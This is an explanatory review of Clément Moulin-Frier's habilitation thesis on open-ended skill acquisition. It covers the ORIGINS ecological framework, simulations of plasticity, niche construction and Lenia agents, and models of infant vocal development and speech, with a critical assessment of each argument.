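# Clément Moulin-Frier's habilitation thesis, "The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition" (2022)

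## The thesis, its central idea and its framework

*The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition* is the habilitation thesis of Clément Moulin-Frier, a French researcher whose work combines artificial intelligence and cognitive science. It is about how humans came to endlessly invent new problems and learn to solve them, and how artificial systems might come to do the same. A habilitation (HDR, for *habilitation à diriger des recherches*) is a French qualification above the doctorate that allows a researcher to supervise doctoral students. Candidates usually earn it with a synthesis of their past work, and this thesis brings together about a decade of studies.

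Moulin-Frier defended the thesis on 7 December 2022 at the Bordeaux centre of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science (Inria's defence announcement, 2022). The reviewers were Jean-Baptiste Mouret of Inria, Yukie Nagai of the University of Tokyo and Dan Dediu of the University of Barcelona. The examiners were David Ha, Nicolas Bredeche and Emmanuel Dupoux, and the mentor was Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria.

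Moulin-Frier finished a doctorate at Grenoble in 2011 on how communication systems emerge in populations of simulated vocal agents (curriculum vitae, 2020). He then spent three years in Bordeaux with Inria's Flowers team, which models children's curiosity and builds it into robots. He went on to work in Barcelona, on robots and social behaviour, and at Cogitai, an American company making software that learns continually. In October 2019 he returned to Flowers in a permanent position and turned to groups of learning agents. From 2020 an Inria grant, ORIGINS, funded a two-year postdoctoral position on the origins of human behaviour as a basis for AI.

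### Learning without a fixed list of tasks

The defence abstract defines open-ended skill acquisition as the ability to keep inventing new problems and to set about learning how to solve them. A chess program can learn to beat every human player, but it didn't invent the problem it solves, because someone else chose chess for it. Such programs often use reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to maximise a reward signal, and the designer decides what earns the reward.

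In *Des machines curieuses pour des humains curieux* (2023), an episode of Inria's podcast *Désassemblons le numérique*, Moulin-Frier contrasted autotelic agents with agents that try to master a single goal fixed beforehand by a designer. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") sets and pursues its own goals, and tries to master a wide variety of them. Its drive is intrinsic motivation, an internal reward for exploring or learning that doesn't depend on any external reward. His example is a baby alone in a room. The baby explores, grabs and throws whatever it can reach, and may put its fingers in the electrical socket, even though it would be safer to wait for a parent to bring food.

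A year after the defence, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) gave a stricter definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a process open-ended for a given observer if, for any time *t*, there is a later time *t′* at which the process produces something that observer considers new. The number of distinct things it produces therefore has no upper limit. An agent that cycles for ever through a finite set of goals does not meet this definition, even if it never stops learning.

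Even an agent that only counts to ten, then to eleven, then to twelve meets the definition if the observer has a low standard for novelty. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either a stricter observer or a second requirement, that the agent generate new *kinds* of goal as well as new goals of the same kind. Human invention clearly includes new kinds of goal.

The definition also has the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, no single person has ever shown open-ended learning, since no agent lives for ever or can be watched for ever. This mildly favours Moulin-Frier's approach, because a population that passes on its skills can come closer to the definition than any of its members. Other agents can also help by suggesting goals, which, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, a solitary agent has to discover unaided.

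### The argument

The defence abstract contains a short argument, which one can lay out as follows:

1. The ability to keep inventing and solving new problems is characteristic of human intelligence.
2. Ecological, evolutionary and cultural processes, interacting at many scales of space and time, shaped that ability.
3. AI and cognitive science mostly study cognitive and social mechanisms within one individual's life.
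4. So anyone who wants to understand the ability, or to reproduce it, should also model the conditions that produced it.

The second premise is hard to deny, but it is too general to commit anyone to much, since the same processes also shaped the human foot. The framework described below includes the more specific claim it needs, about which conditions mattered. The third premise is true with the qualifier "mostly", because in some earlier research competing agents already created ever harder challenges for each other, and some evolutionary algorithms already rewarded diversity as well as performance.

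The argument looks weakest at the step to its conclusion. This step is easy to justify for someone who wants to explain the ability, because an explanation that leaves out what produced a trait is incomplete. An engineer also needs the premise that there is no easier way to get the same ability. Moulin-Frier's team, Flowers, has presented the engineering case as a choice of where to search. Its blog post *An ecological approach to Artificial Intelligence* contrasts researchers who look for the cognitive functions that produce intelligent behaviour with researchers who look for the properties of environments that elicit it.

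### The ORIGINS framework

Moulin-Frier developed the framework with Eleni Nisioti, a colleague in the Flowers team. They first presented it in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020), then revised it in *Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier, 2021). The blog post calls the framework ORIGINS, which is also the name of the grant. The thesis then formalised it, according to the 2026 report on ECOCURL, a publicly funded project that Moulin-Frier led (*Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

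The framework takes its hypotheses from human behavioural ecology, which studies human behaviour as an adaptive response to ecological conditions. This field grew out of anthropology in the 1970s. According to Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, its practitioners assume that human behaviour is highly flexible. They also adopt the "phenotypic gambit", a working assumption that lets them set aside genetic, psychological and social constraints when asking which behaviour is best in an environment. This makes the field easy to combine with reinforcement learning, where an agent also searches for the behaviour that yields the most reward in its environment. But it also means that the hypotheses give little detail about the mechanisms inside the agent, which AI researchers have to build.

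The framework has four components:

- **Environmental complexity**: variation in climate, resources and predators that a population must cope with.
- **Adaptability**: learning and intrinsic motivation in individuals, and the appearance and extinction of species over evolutionary time.
- **Multi-agent dynamics**: cooperation, competition and the stability of groups.
- **Cultural repertoire**: the technologies, forms of communication and social norms that a population passes on by social learning.

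One arrow runs from the environment to adaptability. Nisioti and colleagues explain that natural selection may favour innate behaviour when conditions are constant and plasticity when they vary. Plasticity is an individual's capacity to cope with different conditions within its lifetime, and its simplest form is an inborn rule for switching between behaviours. Learning becomes worthwhile when conditions differ noticeably between generations but change slowly within one, so that an individual's own experience is a better guide than inherited instinct. Lineages can also differ in evolvability, their capacity to change over generations. Meta-reinforcement learning, a close counterpart in AI to these two timescales, trains an agent over many environments so that it becomes good at learning in a new one. The inner loop, in which the agent learns within one environment, resembles an individual's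 development, and the outer loop, which tunes the learner across environments, resembles evolution.

In the framework, the environment also affects group life, because scarce food and dangerous predators change what individuals gain by cooperating or competing. The thesis discusses two accounts of human cooperation. According to the interdependence hypothesis, foragers needed partners, so they had a selfish reason to help people they would need again. The stag hunt models this situation, with hunters working together to bring down an animal that none could take alone. According to the "big mistake" hypothesis, altruism evolved in small groups through kinship and reciprocity, and it persists because evolution has not caught up with larger societies.

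Adaptability and group life then contribute to the cultural repertoire, which includes tools, language, norms and institutions. According to the social complexity hypothesis, language replaced grooming as the way to maintain social bonds when groups grew large. Norms and institutions arose, according to the interdependence account, when reputation alone could no longer control free riding.

The other arrows represent feedback. Organisms change their environment and therefore the pressures on themselves and their descendants, which biologists call niche construction. Populations deplete resources and alter habitats. Competing species can enter an arms race, as in the Red Queen hypothesis, under which competition between species is a main driver of evolution. Culture also changes the environment, and it may affect individual minds directly. For example, language builds sentences from reusable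 parts, which may help people behave more flexibly. The Flowers team attributes the scheme's open-endedness to niche construction, because new skills make the environment more complex, which in turn requires more skills.

ECOCURL arranges the same material in three levels. At the first, complex environments and the presence of other agents drive the evolution of autotelic agents. At the second, these agents' exploration, together with pressure to cooperate and compete, starts a cultural repertoire. At the third, a rich enough repertoire feeds back on the environment, the agents' minds and their groups, making all three more complex and skill acquisition open-ended.

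Curiosity connects the first level to the second. In the Désassemblons le numérique interview, Moulin-Frier hypothesised that curiosity evolved as a way to adapt fast in rapidly changing environments. A curious creature keeps picking up skills with no present use. Some of them turn out to be very valuable when the environment changes, which is why selection would favour curiosity. The others bring no particular advantage but still enter the cultural repertoire. The connection is absent from the 2020 paper, which treated intrinsic motivation only as a topic in AI research. The 2021 version was the first to place it among the traits that a changing environment may have selected for.

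### One turn of the loop

The framework starts from the case of East Africa's Rift Valley between roughly 7 and 2 million years ago. (The two framework papers date the first "modern humans" to this window, which is loose, since it is the period of the early hominins and *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old.) Older theories centred on one decisive change. The savannah hypothesis, for instance, holds that a change in the surroundings favoured walking on two legs, which then let hominins migrate and create new niches. The pulsed climate variability hypothesis instead emphasises instability itself. Lakes in the region expanded quickly and contracted chaotically, and food and predators shifted along with them. Repeated changes in different directions reward the capacity to adapt, rather than the particular adaptation that a single lasting change would reward. The framework depends on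 this capacity.

If the climate dries, specialist species lose their niche and with it their competitive advantage. Generalists are better able to find other food, so fewer of them die out. Nisioti and colleagues stop here, but one can trace the rest of the loop by joining hypotheses that they list separately. The surviving lineages are more plastic and exploratory, and some of their members already have skills that nobody needed before. Because food is scarce, foraging with partners helps, and individuals begin to care who is reliable. Cohesive groups grow, and then need something better than grooming and reputation to stay together. As tools and shared knowledge accumulate, the group partly creates its own environment, with different food available and different rivals, and its children grow up under pressures that the drought did not create.

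Each step is plausible, though the argument depends on all of them, and most are hypotheses about events that left few traces. The climate pulses coincided with hominin evolution, which suggests a connection. But many other animals lived through the same pulses in the same valley without developing institutions, so climate can be at most part of the explanation, and the framework's other components have to account for the rest.

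### How well the argument holds up

Both framework papers concede that there are "many paths" to open-ended skills in AI and that human ecology is one of them. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier defend the choice on practical grounds. Nobody has the computing power to try all possible ecologies, and familiar ones are easier to evaluate because a researcher can ask whether a group of agents is sustainable or equal. Earlier borrowings from outside computer science, such as intrinsic motivation, proved fruitful. Darwinian evolution is also an existence proof, since it has produced human-like open-ended learning at least once. These are good reasons for a research group to bet on human ecology. The existence proof is weaker than it sounds, however, because it shows only that the entire history of life on Earth was sufficient. It does not show that the four components and their arrows are the part of that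 history that produced open-ended learning.

Language models are a more serious problem for the engineering version of the argument, because they have acquired a very broad range of skills without ever having had to survive droughts as a population. The reply is that they got these skills from humans, whose ancestors did. The text they train on is a large part of the human cultural repertoire, so they draw on that evolutionary history indirectly. ECOCURL describes their command of language as "inherited from pre-training" and contrasts it with competence that emerges from an agent's own interactions with its environment.

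This reply is correct but limited. It fits the third level of the framework well, since it shows how much a rich repertoire can do for a learner that acquires it. But if a system can take over the products of human evolution by reading them, an engineer has much less reason to run that evolution again. This leaves the narrower claim that a system which inherits its skills in this way may still depend on people to decide what it should learn next. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue for something close to this in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They say that current models learn essentially nothing once deployed, and that human experts choose the data and the training recipes, a job that a child does for itself. Their remedy also borrows from biology, with one optimisation process on an evolutionary timescale and another on a developmental one. Dupoux sat on Moulin-Frier's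 jury, so the agreement is not entirely independent. It also concerns who directs the learning, and a model can be extremely capable even if someone else directs what it learns.

The evidence on tool use, the best-documented case in the framework papers, only partly supports the ecological hypotheses. In food-gathering societies, tool use correlates with the risk of shortage, mobility and climate, which is broadly consistent with the framework's arrow from the environment. In food-producing societies, those correlations disappear and group size matters instead. Nisioti and colleagues report the conjecture that a larger cultural repertoire stabilises societies and dampens the influence of the environment. This may well be true, but it fits poorly with a framework that relies on culture to make the environment ever more demanding. Both could hold if culture shields people from the climate while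 making their social world more complicated. The framework would then need to distinguish the two effects, but its diagram gives no sign or size for any arrow.

Because the framework's arrows run in both directions, almost any correlation fits it. If climate predicts tool use, that supports the forward arrow, and if it does not, the backward arrow accounts for the exception. The diagram would also look the same whichever of the two rival theories of cooperation won. The framework as a whole is therefore better seen as a set of hypotheses, in which only the single arrows can be tested. The first arrow would lose support if the fossil record showed generalists dying out in dry periods as fast as specialists, or if simulated populations became just as adaptable in uniform and constant surroundings as in varied ones. The third level is much harder to test because, as ECOCURL acknowledges, no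 general measure of open-endedness exists.

Simulation helps here because an experimenter can break the circle. In their 2021 paper, Nisioti and colleagues took a first step by adding a climate to Jelly Bean World, an existing grid world in which agents move and collect items. The user sets when and where rain falls. Rainfall and nearby lakes determine how humid each cell is, and humidity slows the drying of the lakes when the rain stops. Food and trees then appear mostly near the larger lakes. In the demonstration, rain came in pulses, and the researchers compared the patterns of lakes and food in wet and dry periods. The agents cannot influence the rain, so any influence runs only from the rain to the agents. Nisioti and colleagues also predicted that standard deep reinforcement learning would struggle with the shifting conditions. They expected meta-reinforcement learning to be poorly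 suited to them too, because researchers usually train it on tasks drawn separately, whereas the conditions in a climate follow one another in sequence. They acknowledged that this environment covered only the first level of the framework and had no tool use.

### Three questions and six studies

The defence abstract arranges Moulin-Frier's work under three questions, which correspond roughly to the three levels, and places two studies under each.

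| Question | Studies |
|---|---|
| Which ecological conditions favour the evolution of skill acquisition? | *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability* (2022); *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata* (2022) |
| How can a cultural repertoire get started in a population of adaptive agents? | *Self-Organization of Early Vocal Development in Infants and Machines* (2014); *COSMO* (2015) |
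| What part does cultural evolution play in the open-ended growth of human skills? | *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020); *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) |

The studies' dates affect how much support they can lend the ORIGINS framework. Both speech studies, in the middle row, are at least five years older than the framework's first version. Neither began as a test of it, and Moulin-Frier fitted them into it afterwards, as the habilitation format encourages.

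## Changing environments and the evolution of adaptable agents

Moulin-Frier first asks which ecological conditions favour the evolution of skill acquisition. This question concerns the ORIGINS arrow from the environment to adaptability. The first study, *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022), tests this link in a deliberately small simulation without bodies, food or behaviour, in which each individual consists of three numbers.

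### Niches, climate and genome

The world is a line of up to 100 niches running from south to north. Each niche has a state, a single number that represents its conditions. A climate function sets the state of the middle niche in every generation, and each step north adds 0.01, so the states of all the niches rise and fall together.

The state also determines a niche's capacity, the number of individuals it can hold, which equals the state multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the number of niches. In a world of 100 niches, a niche with state 2 holds 20 individuals and one with state 0.2 holds 2. A niche whose state is zero or below can't hold any. Because capacity is divided by the number of niches, adding niches does not make room for a larger population.

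The three numbers in the genome are a preferred state (μ), a plasticity (σ) and a mutation rate (*r*). Offspring inherit all three with small random changes. The mutation rate sets the typical size of those changes, including changes to itself, so evolvability can also evolve.

Fitness comes from a tolerance curve, which ecologists use to describe how well an organism copes as conditions move away from its optimum. Here it is a normal distribution centred on the preferred state, where *e* is the state of the niche:

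*f*(*e*) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(*e* − μ)² / (2σ²))

In the model, the area under this curve is always one, so greater plasticity widens the curve but also lowers its peak.

If a specialist with a σ of 1 and a generalist with a σ of 2 prefer the same state, their fitness in that state is about 0.40 and 0.20 respectively. The specialist stays fitter until conditions are about 1.36 units away, where both have a fitness of about 0.16. At two units, the generalist is more than twice as fit (0.12 against 0.05). Individuals survive only within 2σ of their preferred state, so the specialist dies beyond two units and the generalist beyond four. The crossover distance scales with σ, so with σ values of 0.01 and 0.02 the fitness curves cross at 0.0136, a little more than one niche away.

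### Who gets to reproduce

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compared three selection rules. Under their main rule, niche-limited competition, each niche fills up separately. Individuals compete in every niche where they can survive, and fitter ones are more likely to reproduce there. Under population-wide competition, all individuals compete with each other on their average fitness across niches. Under the third rule, a lottery, each niche also fills up separately, but all individuals that can survive there are equally likely to reproduce.

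The choice of rule strongly affects whether plasticity is favoured. Suppose, extending the example, that the niches lie one unit apart. The specialist can live in five of them and the generalist in nine. Their total fitness across those niches is almost identical (0.99 and 0.98) because both curves enclose the same area, but the specialist's average is 0.20 and the generalist's only 0.11. Competition on the average therefore penalises plasticity as long as the specialist has somewhere to live. Niche-limited competition gives the generalist four more places to reproduce in exchange for its lower peak, and in the lottery it gains those places without any disadvantage from that lower peak.

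### What happened under each climate

The researchers ran each setting 20 times. In a constant climate with a single niche, plasticity fell to almost nothing, as it had in earlier models. With many niches, plasticity persisted under niche-limited competition, but only if the niches were poor. Specialists took over in rich environments, and plasticity disappeared under population-wide competition even with 100 niches. Evolvability fell below 10⁻¹⁰ in every constant environment tested under the main rule, which makes sense because a well-adapted lineage gains little from mutation in an unchanging world.

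This fits the framework's first arrow, since adaptability almost disappeared where the environment was both uniform and constant. However, plasticity was also advantageous in a constant climate if conditions differed from place to place. In this model, variation in space has part of the effect that the framework attributes to climate pulses.

A population can also spread over many niches without all its members being generalists. Under niche-limited competition in a constant climate, individuals preferred different states, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the lottery, the standard deviation was only 0.01, and the population occupied a similar number of niches through tolerance alone.

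When the climate followed a regular cycle, evolvability became useful too. With 100 niches and niche-limited competition, populations survived small cycles (amplitude 0.2) at any speed, but medium ones (amplitude 1) only if they were slow. Fast cycles of amplitude 8 wiped them out, but when a cycle of that size took 750 generations, the average preferred state followed the climate. Plasticity and evolvability both stayed high and rose twice per cycle, once at each transition. An earlier study of virtual cells had found that fast change favours plasticity and slow change favours evolvability, but Nisioti and Moulin-Frier found no case where a population relied on only one. Under the other two rules, populations survived only very small and fast cycles, and their preferences hardly moved.

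In the third kind of climate, noise, the state was drawn at random around a fixed mean in every generation. Populations with a single niche always died out. With many niches and moderate noise, population-wide competition led to an early mass extinction, the lottery produced high plasticity and low evolvability, and niche-limited competition produced high levels of both. The researchers explain that selection on fitness limits plasticity, so populations must also adapt through mutation. In poor environments, even under niche-limited competition, the population survived only at the lowest noise level, because many niches kept losing their entire capacity.

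So variability favours adaptability in this model, but only if the changes are small or slow enough to survive and there are other niches to live in. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier see hints of two hypotheses about human evolution, one linking bursts of species turnover to climate change and the other linking adaptability to climatic variability. The model shows that such a mechanism can work, but these remain hints because nobody fitted its amplitudes or capacities to the Rift Valley.

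### Agents that alter their niches

In the 2022 model, the climate affects the population, but the population cannot change its environment. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) adds this feedback. It keeps the climate constant and gives each individual a fourth gene, which sets how much it raises or lowers the state of any niche where it reproduces. Half of the accumulated change carries over to the next generation. If the residents of a niche together add 0.1 per generation, its state settles 0.2 above the natural level. If they leave, the surplus halves every generation.

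Raising the state makes room for more individuals, much as nest-building does, while lowering it can keep competitors out. The paper gives the example of pines, which shed needles that make fires more likely, and the fires kill less fire-resistant species.

The number of niches again mattered most. Under population-wide competition, all ten populations with a single niche died out, compared with four of ten with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. The contrast with a single niche is unlikely to be chance, though the differences among the other three settings could easily be. In a single niche, everyone's alterations accumulate in the same place, and conditions swing too widely for the population to adapt. With more niches, individuals can move away while the alterations fade.

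Niche construction also made populations more adaptable, raising plasticity under population-wide competition and evolvability under niche-limited competition. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suspect that high plasticity would have been a handicap in the second case. Very plastic individuals reproduce in many niches and so alter many, which would make it harder for the residents of any one niche to push its state in the same direction.

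An arms race developed in nine of the ten runs with 100 niches and population-wide competition. The population gathered in a narrow band of niches and, by chance, began to push the state slightly up or down. Individuals that preferred the new conditions did better, which allowed the population to enter the next niche, where it pushed the same way. The population ended up at the northern edge of the world in four runs and at the southern edge in five.

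This is a very simple version of the loop that, according to the Flowers team, makes skill acquisition open-ended. The loop kept conditions changing but did not produce anything open-ended. Populations got stuck at an edge, moved back and forth between the same niches, or died out. The state of a niche is a single number, so nothing the population does to it can create a new kind of problem. The model therefore could not have supported the team's idea, and its failure to do so is not evidence against it.

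### Tolerance is not learning

The most important omission from both models is learning. Plasticity is a number in the genome, and a plastic individual is born able to tolerate a wider range of conditions but acquires no skill during its life. The models also can't be used to test the framework's claim about when learning is advantageous, because conditions change only between generations and individuals have no time within a lifetime to try something, fail and improve.

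Nisioti and Moulin-Frier acknowledge other gaps. The tolerance curve assumes that plasticity carries a fitness penalty, which biologists often dispute for real organisms, and nothing limits how plastic an individual can become. The 2022 model also has no competing species, so it cannot address the Red Queen hypothesis.

The Flowers team nevertheless drew a lesson for AI from the 2022 study. They wrote that limiting competition to niches promotes generalism, while most work on meta-reinforcement learning still uses survival of the fittest. But this lesson depends on how an individual's average is calculated. In the 2023 paper, the average covers only the niches where the individual can survive, so a specialist's failures elsewhere don't lower it. A developer who trains an agent on many tasks would normally count the failures too. The specialist and the generalist in the example above would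 then score about the same, which makes the case against population-wide competition much weaker.

The team called letting plasticity emerge from behaviour an important next step. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) moved in that direction by evolving neural networks in a world that does not reset between generations.

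### Patterns that keep themselves together

In the niche models, individuals exist from the start. The other study under the thesis's first question starts without any bodies, and the researchers looked for laws of physics under which something like a simple animal would form and stay intact. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues described it in *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata* (2022), eleven months before the defence. Their journal version, *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), contains the full set of tests.

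A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same rule, each according to the cells around it. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are either on or off, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Lenia is a continuous version in which a cell can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step, the computer takes a weighted sum of the values of each cell's neighbours, converts that sum into growth or decay, and adds the result to the cell's value. A moving pattern must grow at the front and decay at the back. With most settings, patterns spread across the whole grid or vanish. Researchers had found moving patterns by hand, but these often died when they hit an obstacle.

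Hamon and colleagues used ten such rules at once, with 132 adjustable parameters, and also let the search adjust the starting pattern. They put obstacles in a separate layer of the grid, and a fixed rule destroys any matter that enters an obstacle. The patterns have no sensors, so an obstacle can affect them only by deforming them, which is closer to touch than to sight.

To find good parameters, the team used a method first developed to model curiosity in children. It sets itself a variety of goals and reuses what it learned from earlier ones. A goal here is a position on the grid that the pattern should reach in 50 steps. The search runs as follows:

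1. Try 40 random sets of parameters and record where the matter ends up.
2. Choose a new target position, usually a little further than any reached so far.
3. Take the stored parameters that came closest to the target and improve them by gradient descent (many small adjustments, each reducing the error), in most rounds after a random mutation.
4. Test the result with 20 random arrangements of obstacles, store it, and go back to step 2, for 120 rounds in all.

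The obstacles were only in the far half of the grid, so the search first found patterns that held together and moved a little, then faster ones, and finally some that could get through the obstacles.

The researchers then tested the stored results for much longer than the 50 steps of the search. Patterns that remained a single coherent body and travelled a minimum distance went through 50 simulations of 2,000 steps, each with 24 obstacles, including one directly in the pattern's path. Hamon and colleagues count a pattern as a "sensorimotor agent" if it survives at least 95% of these simulations, or at least 48 of the 50.

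Ten independent runs of the search method produced 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 gave moving patterns and 261 passed the obstacle test, with at least one success in nine of the ten runs. Random search tried 117,000 sets and found 30 moving patterns, of which 20 passed. The 1,600 sets are only the results that the method kept from about as many simulations as random search ran, so it had thirteen times as many successes for similar computation. However, a larger share of random search's moving patterns passed (two-thirds against just over half), possibly because some of the method's moving patterns came from early rounds without obstacles. The method's clearest advantages were the number of moving patterns it found and their speed, as it found all 91 of the patterns that moved fastest among obstacles.

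The best patterns also coped with conditions absent from the search. They almost always survived among as many as 48 obstacles, and most still worked at other sizes, although fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. When the researchers erased part of one pattern, it regrew and changed direction, which suggests that its obstacle avoidance is a by-product of repairing itself. Several remained distinct when they met copies of themselves, even though the search had only dealt with one pattern at a time. In some cases a collision produced a third pattern that behaved like the first two.

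Whether these patterns are agents depends on the definition. They qualify under the one used by Hamon and colleagues, which requires a system to form its own body, maintain it and do something functional in its environment. The team has become more careful with the word since the preprint, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), which called any pattern that passed the stability filter an "agent". The journal version calls such a pattern a "stable soliton" until it has also passed the movement and obstacle tests.

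The Lenia study bears less directly on the thesis's question than the niche models do. A pattern in Lenia has a skill but doesn't acquire it, since the pattern's rules stay fixed while it exists. Curiosity drives the search algorithm, not the patterns, and the researchers chose both the kind of goal and the obstacles. No population of patterns competes or passes on variations, so natural selection plays no part. The study shows that some laws can produce robust individuals and that a well-designed search can find those laws, but it doesn't show that evolution would favour them.

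Hamon and colleagues raise the missing step themselves when they ask under what conditions evolution could begin inside such a world without an outside algorithm. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a version of Lenia that conserves the total amount of matter, is one line of work towards this. It also lets patterns with different rules share a grid, where they have to compete for that matter.

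## From babbling to shared culture

The simulations of niches and cellular automata cover only the emergence of adaptable individuals. At the upper two levels of the framework, Moulin-Frier asks how a population of such individuals starts a cultural repertoire, and how that repertoire widens what they can learn. His two studies of the first question are both about speech, which each child has to learn with its own body but which is useful only if other people use the same sounds.

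### Learning to use a voice

Infants play with their voices long before they talk. Until about three months they squeal and growl, from three to seven months they make vowel-like sounds, and at around seven months they begin to babble in syllables. The language around them has little influence on their sounds until about ten months. Earlier computer models reproduced this order with separately programmed phases of babbling and imitation. In *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (2014), Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer asked whether the order could arise by itself in a learner that seeks progress.

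Their learner controls a simulated vocal tract. Each vocalisation lasts 800 milliseconds and consists of two commands in a row. A command has nine settings, seven for the shape of the vocal tract, one for air pressure and one for voicing. The learner hears the loudness and the two lowest resonances of the sound, which distinguish vowels, in two short windows. It therefore has to discover how 18 motor values produce six auditory ones, and it repeats the following steps:

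1. Choose a target sound, preferably of a kind at which it has recently been improving.
2. Use its current model of its own voice to guess which commands would produce that sound.
3. Make the sound and measure how close it came to the target.
4. Update both its model of its voice and its record of where it is improving.

The measure of success, called competence, is

*c* = exp(−‖*s*_g − *s*‖)

where *s*_g is the target, *s* is the sound produced and the double bars stand for the distance between them. A perfect hit scores 1 and a miss by one unit scores 0.37. Progress is the covariance between time and competence over recent attempts at similar targets. Suppose that four attempts at one kind of sound score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while four attempts at another all score 0.9. The learner prefers the first kind, although it is better at the second. A sound that it always misses by the same distance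 doesn't attract it either.

The researchers ran nine simulations of 240,000 vocalisations each. They describe one in detail, and its output changed as follows:

| Vocalisations | Silent | Sound in one window | Sound in both windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30,000 | 45% | 37% | 17% |
| 30,000 to 150,000 | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| After 150,000 | 2% | 17% | 82% |

The researchers drew the boundaries between these stages by hand, and the order is only a tendency. Seven of the nine runs started with a mixture of silence and half-formed sounds, and six reached a stage of mainly full sounds. In two runs, this mixture appeared in the third stage, after a stage of more advanced sounds. Moulin-Frier and colleagues point out that the learning method can cause forgetting, so the learner sometimes returns to sounds it had already mastered.

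Much of this order comes from the simulated body. The vocal tract is silent at rest, and silence always sounds the same, so it is the easiest target to reach. Half-formed sounds vary in three auditory dimensions and fully formed ones in all six. The researchers say that a clear sequence requires some sounds to be harder to control than others. They did not compare this learner with one that picked targets at random, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeking progress from the effect of the body.

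Their second experiment gives better evidence for the role of progress. Here the learner also hears two adult sounds, and before each attempt it uses the same measure of progress to choose between copying one of them and pursuing its own target. The learner updates its model after every 400 vocalisations. For the first 450 updates, copying brought no progress, so the learner mainly pursued its own targets. Then copying began to bring progress, and the learner copied about half the time. Once it could reproduce the adult sounds well, it increasingly returned to its own targets. The researchers repeated this with three different pairs of adult sounds. The early vocalisations were much the same each time, but the later ones shifted towards the sounds the learner had heard.

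This suggests why infants might ignore the sounds of their language at first. It also leads to the prediction that infants would start copying adults earlier if the adults made easier sounds, such as growls. Imitation is easier in the model than in life, because the adult sounds already suit the learner's vocal tract, while a real infant has to translate sounds from a much larger one. The model's adults also don't react to the learner. Their sounds are there from the start, so the learner joins an existing culture.

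### One model for speaker and listener

*COSMO (“Communicating about Objects using Sensory–Motor Operations”)*, which Moulin-Frier published in 2015 with Julien Diard, Jean-Luc Schwartz and Pierre Bessière, addresses the origin of a shared set of sounds. The model is also relevant to an old dispute about how listeners understand speech. In motor theories, listeners work out which gestures the speaker made, while in auditory theories they recognise the sound directly. Combined theories allow both.

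Moulin-Frier, Laurent and colleagues (2012), in *Adverse conditions improve distinguishability of auditory, motor and perceptuo-motor theories of speech*, had already turned this dispute into mathematics. They assume that each agent can both speak and listen, and carries a model of the whole exchange in its head. The model has five variables: the object *O* that the speaker means, the gesture *M*, the sound *S*, the object *O′* that the listener understands, and *C*, which equals 1 if the two objects match. An "object" here can be any unit that both sides share, such as a syllable. One joint distribution contains everything the agent knows:

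P(*O*, *M*, *S*, *O′*, *C*) = P(*O*) × P(*M* | *O*) × P(*S* | *M*) × P(*O′* | *S*) × P(*C* | *O*, *O′*)

From left to right, the factors express how often each object comes up, which gestures a speaker uses for it, what sound a gesture makes, which object a sound suggests, and whether the two objects are the same. If all objects are equally common, each theory of perception corresponds to a different query:

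- **Auditory:** P(*O′* | *S*), which the agent can read off directly.
- **Motor:** P(*O* | *S*) ∝ Σ_M P(*M* | *O*) P(*S* | *M*), which adds up all the gestures that could have made the sound.
- **Combined:** P(*O′* | *S*, *C* = 1), which requires the two objects to match and is proportional to the product of the other two answers.

For example, suppose the sound of an unclear syllable favours "ba" over "da" by 60% to 40%, but the gestures that could have produced it favour "da" by 70% to 30%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.18 for "ba" and 0.28 for "da", so the combined listener hears "da" with a probability of about 61%. The same distinction applies to speakers. A motor speaker goes straight from the object to a gesture, while an auditory speaker looks for a gesture whose sound would make a listener think of the right object.

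Moulin-Frier and colleagues proved that the motor and auditory queries give indistinguishable results when there is no noise and speakers do not differ. In this model, therefore, experiments with clear speech from a familiar voice cannot settle the dispute.

The 2015 study used the same kind of agent to investigate how a sound system emerges. Languages differ widely in their sounds, but some patterns recur in most of them. The simulated agents arrived at the main regularities of human vowels, stop consonants (such as *b*, *d* and *g*) and syllables. Linguists already knew these regularities, so the model explains them after the fact, but a strength of the model is that one set of principles covers all three.

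COSMO explains the form of a code better than why the code exists, because its agents already have something to communicate about and a way to check whether they understood each other. The framework would have to derive both from ecology and group life. *COSMO SylPhon* (Barnaud, Diard and colleagues, 2018) later brought the model closer to the study of babbling. It found that agents learn to tie each consonant to a specific gesture if they start with a procedure based on a theory of how infants' speech develops. How a learner starts can therefore affect the code it ends up with, though here the researchers supplied the starting procedure.

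### Inventing goals with other people's words

Moulin-Frier's third question is what a culture adds once it exists. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) starts from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's observation that children use speech to come up with new plans and goals. Its autotelic agent, IMAGINE, similarly uses language to come up with new goals.

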